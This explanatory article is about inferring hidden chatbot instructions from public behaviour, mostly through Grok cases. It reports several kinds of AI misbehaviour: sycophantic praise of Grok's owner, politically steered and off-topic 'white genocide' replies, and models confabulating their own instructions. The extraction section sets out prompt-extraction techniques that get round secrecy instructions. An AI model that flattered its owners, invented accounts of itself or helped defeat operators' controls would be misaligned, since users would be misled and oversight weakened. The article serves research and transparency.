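# Inferring hidden instructions in deployed chatbots from their public behavior

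## What hidden instructions are and where they can sit

A hidden instruction is an undisclosed directive from a chatbot's developer or operator that shapes the chatbot's answers. The developer trains the underlying model and the operator runs the product; often one company does both. Many hidden instructions are mundane directions about length, tone or formatting. But others can make a chatbot praise its owner or avoid discussing a politician, so users, journalists and researchers try to infer any such instructions from answers that anyone can collect.

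In November 2025, a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. Grok said James was more athletic but Musk was ahead in "holistic fitness" because he worked 80 to 100 hours a week. When the user asked it to choose one, Grok answered "Elon Musk". Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* collects similar replies, including one that named Musk as the single greatest person in modern history.

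These replies are likely to make readers suspect that someone at xAI told Grok to flatter its owner. Musk instead said that users had worded their questions to provoke absurd answers, as Engadget reported in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions were open-ended. The replies alone cannot settle this, because such praise could have entered at several points between the question and the answer.

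### The path of a message

A chatbot's operator directs the model's answers with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, write this as *f*ₚ(*q*) = LM(*p*, *q*), where the service *f* passes the user's query *q* to a language model LM together with a prompt *p* that the user does not see. Anyone with permission to edit *p* can change the answers for every user at once, without retraining the model.

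The system prompt is the fastest layer to change. In February 2025, when xAI left Grok's prompt open to view, X users noticed a new line telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, told them the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. Behavior caused by a prompt edit tends to start and stop abruptly. The same talking point may also appear in unrelated conversations, as in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The model can sometimes reproduce the prompt, because the text is in its context whenever it answers.

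A model can also receive more than one system prompt at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through the API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. GPT-5 correctly answered 2025-08-15. A model cannot have learned today's date in training, so something must have supplied it at run time. Willison then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the same date in French, so OpenAI's text was still in place alongside his. *TO OPENAI*, a developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes what the developer took to be the injected message, which is mostly advice against heavy formatting.

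Instructions in a published system prompt are not hidden, even if they steer answers on a political subject. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbot. The one for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about two other models that the company had suspended in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. In the notice, Anthropic gives the model the facts, which are too recent for its training data, and asks it to describe the controls fairly without offering personal opinions.

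An operator can also insert text after a conversation starts. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, a command that keeps the model working until it meets a goal. Willison found that the feature seems to consist mainly of two prompt files, which the software injects at the end of a turn. Engineers can rewrite such files as quickly as a system prompt. Testers can recognize inserted instructions by their timing, because the resulting behavior appears late in a conversation or only after a trigger. A trigger is the condition (a topic, phrase, date or type of user) under which an instruction takes effect. A tester who opens a new chat for every question may never see the behavior.

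Search results are an unusual layer because people outside the company write them. In July 2025 xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, had been giving a strange answer to the question "What is your surname?" Having no surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Anyone who can get a page or post into the results can change this layer as soon as the search tool picks it up, though the company still decides when the model searches and how much weight the results get. xAI addressed the problem by adding text to the prompt that told Grok not to trust third-party sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). Searching also brought Musk's opinions into Grok 4's answers when the model looked up his posts on disputed questions. Answers that depend on search shift with the news, echo the wording of recent posts and change when the tester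 switches search off.

All this text then goes through the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A company can build a directive into them by rewarding some answers and penalizing others, or by training on examples that follow the rule. A trained-in rule doesn't exist as text at run time, so there is no text to extract. It usually survives changes to the prompt, and it follows the model into other products. Only people who can train the model can change the rule, and retraining is slow. When xAI wanted to stop Grok 4 from deferring to Musk's views, it rewrote the prompt at once and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder (2025) reported. A company can also intervene without retraining. For a 2024 demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic located the parts of the network that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, so that Claude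 steered even love stories towards the bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* calls this much more involved than editing a prompt.

The model that handles a message can also vary. *GPT-5*, by Willison, quotes the launch documentation's description of a router, software that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model depending on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. Users who reach their limit get a smaller version. The operator controls the routing and can presumably adjust it without retraining the large models. From outside, a switch of model looks like a change in style, speed or competence, and if the switch depends on the subject, an observer can easily mistake it for a rule about that subject.

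The output filter comes last. It is separate software that blocks or replaces an answer after the model has written it. In late 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", the answer broke off partway and was replaced by the error message "I'm unable to produce a response." A news report in the AI Incident Database describes this sequence and gives OpenAI's explanation that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), the tool had flagged it for privacy protection.

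Outsiders could have located this block fairly well without OpenAI's help. A model that declines a question normally writes a refusal rather than erasing half an answer. Willison noted in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the same names caused no trouble through the API, which suggests the block was in the consumer app rather than the weights. The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that "David Mayer" worked again within days while "Jonathan Turley" and several other names still produced the error, so someone could evidently unblock one name without unblocking the others.

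ChatGPT's own explanations were unreliable. It told The Independent that the cause might be "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" or a problem in its filtering mechanisms. It told The New York Times, in effect, that it did not know. The model has no access to software that acts on its text afterwards, so its filtering explanation was a guess, even though it was close to the truth. A confabulation is a plausible but invented account that a model gives of its own instructions or reasons.

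### One answer, several possible causes

A habit that a chatbot learned in training can look like the result of a hidden instruction. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training, though an outsider might reasonably have suspected a whimsical line in the prompt.

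ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality whose system prompt asked for playful language, though the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then audited the reward signal it had used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread beyond the personality OpenAI had rewarded it in, as creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's output was then used as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

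OpenAI found the cause of the goblin references after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it added a line to the Codex prompt telling the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were relevant. Someone who noticed the references and then came across that line would have found a genuine instruction about goblins, but one written to suppress the behavior.

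Grok's praise of Musk has just as many possible explanations. The system prompt may have included an instruction to praise him. Training may have rewarded flattering answers, either deliberately or as a side effect of rewarding something else. Grok may have searched X and found posts by Musk's admirers. Or xAI may have done nothing in particular, since models pick up associations from their training text and plenty of text about Musk is adoring. A filter is an unlikely cause of praise such as Grok's comparisons of Musk with LeBron James, because filters block answers rather than write them.

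The layers also act together. In July 2025, after xAI had changed Grok's prompt, the chatbot produced antisemitic posts. This did not surprise Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University. He pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that developers first train such models on unfiltered online data, and that the models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because similar changes do not make other companies' models racist. If both are right, the edit triggered behavior that training had already made possible. Deleting the edited line might then stop the behavior even though the line contained no instruction to produce it.

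### What one screenshot shows

A chatbot's answers also vary by chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. People who type the same question can therefore get different answers even when every layer is unchanged.

A screenshot, if genuine, proves that an answer is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. Musk once posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the technology news outlet The Information "garbage". When NBC News asked Grok again, it repeatedly got a description of a "well-regarded tech news outlet", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Both reports can be honest. If an answer has probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *n* people gets it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 500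 people ask and the answer comes up once in a hundred tries, that chance is over 99%, and the person who gets the odd answer is the one who posts it. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages in which the user set the answer up.

Paired screenshots have the same weakness. Gizmodo describes a pair in which Grok agreed that population decline brought down the Roman Empire when the user attributed the view to Musk, and rejected it when the user attributed it to Bill Gates. If Grok agreed with this view at random half the time, whatever the name, a single pair would come out that way one time in four. Ten pairs with the same result would be hard to explain by chance.

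The comparisons with athletes are better evidence than a single screenshot, because different users asked different versions of the question in public and the answers leaned the same way. But nobody knows how many unremarkable replies users didn't share. Engadget reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, which would make counting even harder.

### The four questions

An outsider who suspects a hidden instruction has four things to find out:

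1. Does the behavior occur, and how often?
2. Does an instruction cause it?
3. Where does the instruction sit?
4. Who ordered it, and why?

Evidence that is strong on one of these can be useless on the next. Repeated sampling can establish that Grok favors Musk without showing why. Recovering a line of the prompt shows where an instruction sits, but as with the goblins, that instruction may not be the cause of what people noticed.

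Outsiders learned an unusual amount about the misinformation line of February 2025. They had its wording and its place in the prompt, and xAI confirmed both. The public has only the company's account of who ordered it and why. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk "was not involved at any point". After the May 2025 episode, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and, as Platformer noted, did not say who had made it.

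Authorship matters most when an employee alleges that a company's leaders secretly turned a chatbot to their own purposes, because the allegation is about what those people did. An engineer could add the same sentence to a prompt alone or on the chief executive's order, and the chatbot's answers would be the same. Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here the ratio is about 1, so the answers alone give no reason to prefer either explanation. They may still be strong evidence that an instruction exists, which is often what outsiders doubt first. The messages, edit logs and names that would identify its author are inside the company, where an employee may have seen them. A company can also admit that the instruction existed and deny only that its leaders were behind it, as xAI did in February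 2025.

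## Getting a chatbot to recite its instructions

The most direct way to learn a chatbot's system prompt is to ask for it, which researchers call prompt extraction. A model that can repeat, summarize or translate a user's text can usually do the same with the system prompt. Many operators tell the model to keep the prompt secret, but people get around this by asking indirectly, in another language or in small steps over several turns.

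Chatbots will often recite instructions when asked, but the text may not be the real prompt. Their training data includes many system prompts, so they can invent a convincing one and present it as confidently as a real one. Outsiders normally have no original to compare it with, so researchers have looked for other signs that a recitation is genuine.

### Recitations with a known original

Zhang and colleagues started with cases where they had the original prompt. They loaded prompts from three collections into 11 language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, and tried to get them back. They wrote five requests themselves and had GPT-4 write 100 paraphrases, which gave them 105 to try on each prompt. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they used only the 15 best requests on that model. They sent each request in a new conversation.

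Zhang and colleagues counted a recitation as successful if its longest common subsequence with the prompt was at least 90% as long as the prompt. This subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Averaged over the three collections, the method recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B (the lowest rate for any model), 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama 2. When they required every sentence of the prompt to appear exactly, GPT-4's figure fell to 63%.

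The 90% criterion is better suited to copying a product than to finding a hidden rule. A recitation of a 200-token prompt can pass with 20 tokens missing, enough to omit a sentence like the one that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. It can also pass with any number of invented sentences, because the criterion measures only how much of the original is present.

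An outsider has no *p* to put into the formula, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the coverage of each recitation by comparing it with the others from the same chatbot. If the chatbot is copying a real text, differently worded requests should keep producing that text, whereas inventions should vary. They trained this model on 16,000 recitations whose originals they knew, and took the recitation with the highest score as their guess. When the score was above 90%, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was about 80%.

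Those numbers are good, but they only measure how well the score picks out the best copy of a prompt. The experiment didn't include any chatbots without one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried commercial chatbots. In March 2024 they got Claude 3 Sonnet to recite its prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The recitation included the correct date, Wednesday, March 13, 2024, so Claude, like GPT-5, was evidently reading some text supplied at run time. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, had posted a version of the prompt dated March 4. The recitation lacked three sentences from her version and had one that hers didn't, about links and videos.

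The missing sentences covered helping people express views that Claude disagrees with, avoiding stereotypes, and handling controversial topics. Anyone checking Claude for political steering would most want to see those three. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime, because the recitations in different languages agreed. The extra sentence supports this explanation, since a model that merely skipped lines would not have added one. But the agreement is weak evidence, because a model that skipped the same lines every time would also produce matching recitations.

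### Forty-one successes

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to get chatbots to recite their instructions. In January 2026 the agent questioned 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and the researchers reported success with all of them. The agent had 28 approaches, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. It favored approaches that had worked so far, but gave extra weight to those it had rarely tried. For most models, a single request to reflect on their own values and guidelines was enough.

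Zheng and colleagues also compared recitations with each other instead of with the original instructions. They used software to turn each recitation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two recitations is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The consistency score is the average of two figures: the similarity between repeats of one approach and the similarity between different approaches. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction.

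For a few products, the recited prompts could be checked against other copies. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code hands parts of a job to subagents, separate instances of the model with their own prompts. The tool's software runs on the user's computer, and Piebald AI publishes a collection of prompts taken from it. The recited prompt for one subagent, Explore, had a similarity of 0.94 to the text from the software, and both versions forbid the subagent to create, modify or delete files. A recitation from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt that xAI publishes. These checks are convincing because the copies used for comparison don't depend on the model's own account of its instructions.

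The other recoveries are much weaker. By the paper's own grading, only Grok's recitation (2% of the total) was verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases. The remaining 68% gave a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest, which almost any modern chatbot would give with or without a system prompt. In a worked example, Zheng and colleagues compare two such descriptions, find a similarity of 0.891 and call it a successful extraction "with high confidence".

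The agent practically invited some of the models to make something up. With GPT-5.2-codex, it needed 11 turns and ended by asking for a template, presented as a fictional example. The 41 successes include both this case and Claude Opus 4.5, which described its principles but denied having any verbatim document to share.

### Why agreement can mislead

A model may invent much the same instructions however people ask, because its descriptions of itself come from the same weights every time. Agreement between recitations is therefore good evidence of a real prompt only when invented recitations would differ. They almost certainly would for a long text with unusual wording, but invented statements of generic values would also agree, so the likelihood ratio in that case is close to 1.

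Suppose half the models on a service have a system prompt and all of those pass the consistency test. If 90% of the models without a prompt also pass, then passing raises the probability that a model has one from 50% to only about 53%. If only 5% of them pass, the probability rises to about 95%. *Just Ask* does not report the pass rate for models without a prompt, which is needed to choose between these cases. All 41 models passed, and Zheng and colleagues describe no test on a model known to have no prompt.

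This is a serious gap, because some of the 41 may well have had nothing to extract. OpenRouter reaches models through their developer interfaces, where the person making the request normally supplies the system prompt. Some companies add text, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but others may add none. Zheng and colleagues could easily have run the missing control, because 23 of the models have public weights. They could have run one of these with no system prompt and scored the instructions it invented.

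They acknowledge part of the problem in their limitations section, which says that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy when no public original exists. They also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, but could calculate it only where they knew the true prompt.

Their test of defenses lacks the same control. They gave four leading models prompts with known text and measured how closely the recitations matched. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret lowered the average similarity only from 0.719 to 0.676, and a long warning that described the extraction methods lowered it to 0.587. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a lot still leaks, which may be true, but the example prompt they give consists mostly of generic principles and common refusals. A model that described its usual behavior without revealing its prompt would also get a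 fairly high score, and nobody measured how high.

The paper's own data include consistent errors. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named DeepSeek under three approaches, OpenAI under a fourth, and StepFun under only one. A company is unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a competitor, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. So at least one central part of these models' recited "prompts", the developer's name, probably came from their weights.

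All 11 passed the consistency test, and a stricter threshold would not have removed them all. Trinity Mini, from the company Arcee, scored 0.876 even though it gave both OpenAI and DeepSeek as its developer. The strictest threshold for which Zheng and colleagues give results is 0.85, which fewer than half the models reached.

When reciting their instructions, 26.8% of the models got their developer's name wrong, but the share of recovered prompts that are fake could be higher or lower. A model with a real prompt that doesn't mention its developer might guess the name, and another might name its developer correctly but invent everything else. Still, the developer's name is the easiest part of a recitation for an outsider to check, and there is no reason to trust the parts nobody can check more than the name.

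### The Grok line of February 2025

People had better evidence than agreement for the misinformation line in Grok's prompt, because they could compare the recited text with the chatbot's behavior.

Within days of its release, Grok 3 named Trump when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. xAI then added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). On the weekend of February 22 and 23, users noticed that Grok's answer about misinformation had also changed, and that it now listed other public figures and explicitly avoided Musk and Trump. TechCrunch reproduced this once, according to the news item *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change*.

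An X user then asked Grok to list the instructions it followed when looking up the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. eWeek reported that the list included the rule to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading disinformation. Wyatt Walls, an X user who writes about AI and law, posted screenshots of the line. In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, he said the line was in the part of the prompt about search results.

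The recitation alone was suspicious but not conclusive. The question had already brought up disinformation on X, and Musk and Trump are the names a model would most readily associate with it, so a model inventing rules to satisfy the user might have produced a similar rule. The Decoder was right to write "if confirmed" in its first report.

But the recited line also explained the change in Grok's answers, and Babuschkin soon confirmed that it was real. After xAI removed it, Grok began naming Trump again. In effect, xAI had run an ablation, a test that removes one component, such as a line of the prompt, to see whether the behavior goes away. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation" when Fortune put the question to it. This is about the best evidence outsiders ever get that a line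 existed and caused a behavior.

The only account of who was responsible is Babuschkin's, which blamed the former OpenAI employee and cleared Musk. He said that this person "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. According to The Decoder, the company's explanation was that the change slipped through the review before a larger update. Both could be true, but having no review is a different problem from having reviewers who missed a line protecting the owner. Babuschkin did not name the employee, so outsiders could not ask that person for another account.

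He also presented the episode as proof of openness, saying xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see them. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction only kept the prompt from appearing in ordinary answers by accident. Either way, people found the line partly because xAI did little to stop them from reading it. A company that wanted to hide such a rule could have made it much harder to find.

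In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, and took this as a sign of deliberate modification. This time it had no recited instruction to support that inference, so the case was weaker.

### A training document from Claude Opus 4.5

A recited text can be genuine and still not be part of the system prompt. In *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, Willison (2025) describes how Richard Weiss tried to extract the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day Anthropic released it. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections at the beginning of their system prompts, so he was wary when this one produced a section labeled "soul_overview". But the text seemed unusually specific, and when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was a missing parenthetical.

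Weiss then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. They produced a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character, ethics and priorities. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had trained the model on the text, and that it was in the weights rather than the prompt.

Willison had seen the document but held off writing about it because nobody had confirmed it. Askell confirmed on December 2, 2025 that it was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful".

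Ten nearly identical copies of a long, distinctive text are far better evidence that a chatbot is reciting its instructions than ten similar descriptions of being helpful and honest. The wording of an invented text would normally change between attempts. But if developers have set the software to pick the most probable token every time, even an invented text will repeat almost word for word. Testers who rely on exact repetition should therefore leave some randomness on and vary the request.

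The case also qualifies the rule that instructions learned in training leave no text to extract, because the model had learned the document closely enough to reproduce much of it. The text appeared during an attempt to extract the system prompt, and a less careful person would have published it as part of the prompt. Exact repetition had shown that the text existed somewhere, but outsiders had to rely on Weiss's inference about its location until Askell confirmed it.

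### Instructions that nobody can read

Operators can also use a working prompt that nobody can read. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* to protect companies' prompts from theft. They start from a random prompt and adjust it repeatedly until the model answers as it would under the original. If *s* is the original prompt, they look for a replacement *s′* that minimizes the sum of ℓ(*s*, *s′*, *u*) over a set of sample questions *u*, where ℓ measures how much the model's answers under the two prompts differ.

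In one version, the replacement consists of ordinary tokens. An instruction to reply with a pirate accent became a string of nonsense that still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". This version hides little, because the tokens that produce the behavior tend to reveal it.

In the other version, Pape and colleagues directly adjusted the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. The adjusted lists generally don't correspond to any token. On a set of test questions, answers under the obfuscated prompt had an average similarity of 0.82 to answers under the original. Two batches of answers under the original had a similarity of 0.80 to each other, and answers with no system prompt scored 0.73 against the original's. The obfuscated prompt therefore reproduced the original's effect about as well as running the original again did. The method also worked on a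 real prompt that had leaked from a custom chatbot with an anime girlfriend persona.

Pape and colleagues then tested their obfuscation method by attacking it. An attacker who could only send questions to the chatbot did not recover the original prompt. Even when the attacker had full access to the model and the obfuscated prompt, the most successful attack found only single words of the original.

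Only someone with access to the model's internals can use the second version. A developer running its own chatbot has that access, but a business that rents a model through an API usually sends plain text and could use only the version that leaks words. The experiments also used a small Llama model and mostly short instructions about style or simple tasks. They did not test, for example, a rule that takes effect only when a user mentions a particular politician. Pape and colleagues give no example of a company using the technique. Still, their results show that a failed extraction is poor evidence that a chatbot has no hidden instruction, because it could follow one faithfully and have no readable text to recite.

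### What a published prompt leaves out

Several companies now publish their system prompts, though extraction can still be useful. A published prompt is better evidence than a recited one of what a company says it tells its model, but it covers only one layer of the written directions, and often a small part of them.

Anthropic published a full version of its training document in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. This version is newer than the one Weiss recovered, so comparing their lengths does not show how much he missed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) states that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Someone who read only the system prompt when Opus 4.5 came out would have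 missed most of what Anthropic had written to guide the model.

The omitted material mattered for ordinary users. Under the version Weiss recovered, Claude should treat an operator's instructions like those of a relatively trusted employer, The Decoder reported. If an operator limits Claude to coding questions, for example, Claude should keep to that even when a user asks about something else. This helps explain why a business's hidden prompt can override its customers' requests, even if no system prompt mentions this rule.

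Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document, so even the full text does not show exactly how Claude behaves. The goblins in ChatGPT came from a reward signal that nobody had written down as a rule, so publishing every prompt and training document would not have revealed their cause.

A published prompt may also leave out text that the company's software adds elsewhere. The Grok line was in the instructions for handling search results, and a company could easily omit those instructions when it posts the main prompt. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on instructions upstream of the bot's own prompt. Other businesses that build products on a model add their own prompts, which the model's developer doesn't control and may never see.

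Published prompts also go out of date. Nine days after Askell's post, Claude 3's recitation lacked three of the post's sentences. Without Anthropic's records, outsiders could not tell whether the prompt had changed or the model had skipped those sentences each time.

Extraction therefore remains useful for checking published prompts. An outsider can get the chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the result with the official version line by line. An overall similarity score is too crude for this, because a score of 0.89, like the one Zheng and colleagues found for Grok, can mean either that the model paraphrased the official prompt or that the live prompt has an extra sentence about the company's owner. If such a sentence turns up, the tester still has to find out whether the model invented it. Repeating the request in fresh conversations helps, and so does checking whether the chatbot behaves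 as the sentence directs.

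## Sudden changes in Grok and other chatbots

An abrupt change in a chatbot's answers can reveal an instruction that the chatbot does not disclose. A company can change only a few things overnight, so if the answer to the same question changes from one day to the next, there are few possible causes.

When a chatbot's answers change suddenly, many users see the new answers on the same day, so the evidence doesn't depend on one person's screenshot. Outsiders can compare the new answers with earlier ones, and the time of the change with the times of known edits. None of this works for an instruction that was there from the start.

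### Keeping a record

Grok is unusually easy to watch because it replies in public when X users tag it in a thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) searched X minute by minute for its replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and collected 452,045 posts, about 5,400 a day. They were studying how people use the chatbot, but the same method could supply a dated baseline to compare with Grok's replies after a suspected change in its instructions.

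Suppose samples of that size from each of the 68 days before May 14, about 370,000 replies in total, contained none that brought up South Africa in an unrelated thread. By a standard rule of thumb, we could then be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 370,000. If so, the chance of finding three or more such replies in one day's sample would be at most about one in 70,000, so three would be enough to show that something had changed.

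Researchers need to save a chatbot's replies before anyone deletes them. Bobek and colleagues' dataset shrank to 169,137 question-and-answer pairs, partly because they had to drop exchanges with posts they could no longer retrieve. A researcher who starts collecting after a scandal may find that the most useful posts are gone.

Most chatbots answer in private, so researchers have to query them repeatedly to detect changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to other software. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about these changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. Nebius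 added that it makes changes regularly.

Many services don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by using "border inputs", questions for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. The model gives each token a score, and the odds between two tokens with scores *a* and *b* are exp((*a* − *b*)/*T*), where the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. At *T* = 0.1, a change of 0.1 in the gap between two tied tokens shifts the odds from even to about 2.7 to 1, which a few dozen repeats would probably reveal. If one token is 5 points ahead, the same change has no visible effect.

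Anyone who checks for changes often enough will eventually see a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) limits this risk with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. A tester can multiply the e-values from successive checks, and if nothing has changed, their product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

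These monitors can show when a change happened but not what it means. The change might be a software update that no user would notice or a new rule about a politician. The monitors also track developer interfaces, so they may miss an edit to the prompt of a single consumer product, such as Grok on X.

### May 14, 2025

"White genocide" is a conspiracy theory that white people, in this case South African farmers, are the victims of an extermination campaign. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often promoted the claim. When Musk complained in March 2025 that the media never mention white genocide, Grok told a user that no trustworthy sources supported him, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*. On May 12, the first white South Africans the Trump administration had accepted as refugees arrived in the United States. The next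 day Musk shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly stood for murdered white farmers. Grok replied to users that the crosses honored victims of all races.

By xAI's later account, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. During the day, people who asked Grok about unrelated topics began to get paragraphs about South Africa. A baseball account asked for the season statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025) reports that Grok replied four minutes later with the statistics, then moved on to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Other users got the same digression after asking about HBO's name changes or a new haircut.

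Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, documented the pattern first, and others quickly reproduced it. Gizmodo searched X for the word "puppy", found a comedy writer's 2024 post about his dog, and asked Grok "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was "highly contested". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar answer about a photo she had taken at a dog show. CNBC Africa reported that CNBC had reproduced the responses using several X accounts.

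Grok did not do this every time. Gizmodo asked it the same question about a famous joke post on household budgeting and got a sensible answer, and a question about a Time magazine article also got a normal reply. Reports differed widely on how common the behavior was. The Daily Beast cited an NBC News review that found more than 20 off-topic replies, while VentureBeat wrote that Grok was doing it in nearly every thread.

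According to a magazine account in the AI Incident Database, Grok had stopped posting these replies by the afternoon, and most of them had disappeared. Gizmodo's puppy reply was gone by 6:45 PM Eastern time. When Nolan and Smith questioned Grok on Thursday, it gave an answer much like its earlier ones, calling white genocide a "widely debunked claim" (*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, 2025).

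### Grok's account of its own instruction

Several users got Grok to describe the instruction behind these replies, and at least once it did so without being asked. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that in a thread about whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. This deserves some weight as evidence because nobody in the exchange had suggested an instruction, and Grok wrote it while the behavior was still going on, when any such instruction would have been in its context.

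Grok's later explanations are much less reliable. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss the topic, Grok cited X posts and news reports about its own behavior and concluded that they suggested "a deliberate adjustment". This was a guess based on public coverage. By Thursday morning it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. After xAI published its explanation, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts.

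*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes one version of the recited instruction, which told Grok to reflect the claim in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". This would fully explain the off-topic replies, but the close fit is also a reason to doubt it, because a model that has to explain its irrelevant answers is likely to generate a false instruction that accounts for them.

Such a clause is not necessary either. According to Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, independent researchers produced similar replies by putting a short instruction before users' questions. They instructed the model to always treat the claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". A simple instruction can therefore cause this kind of digression, though many other wordings might do the same.

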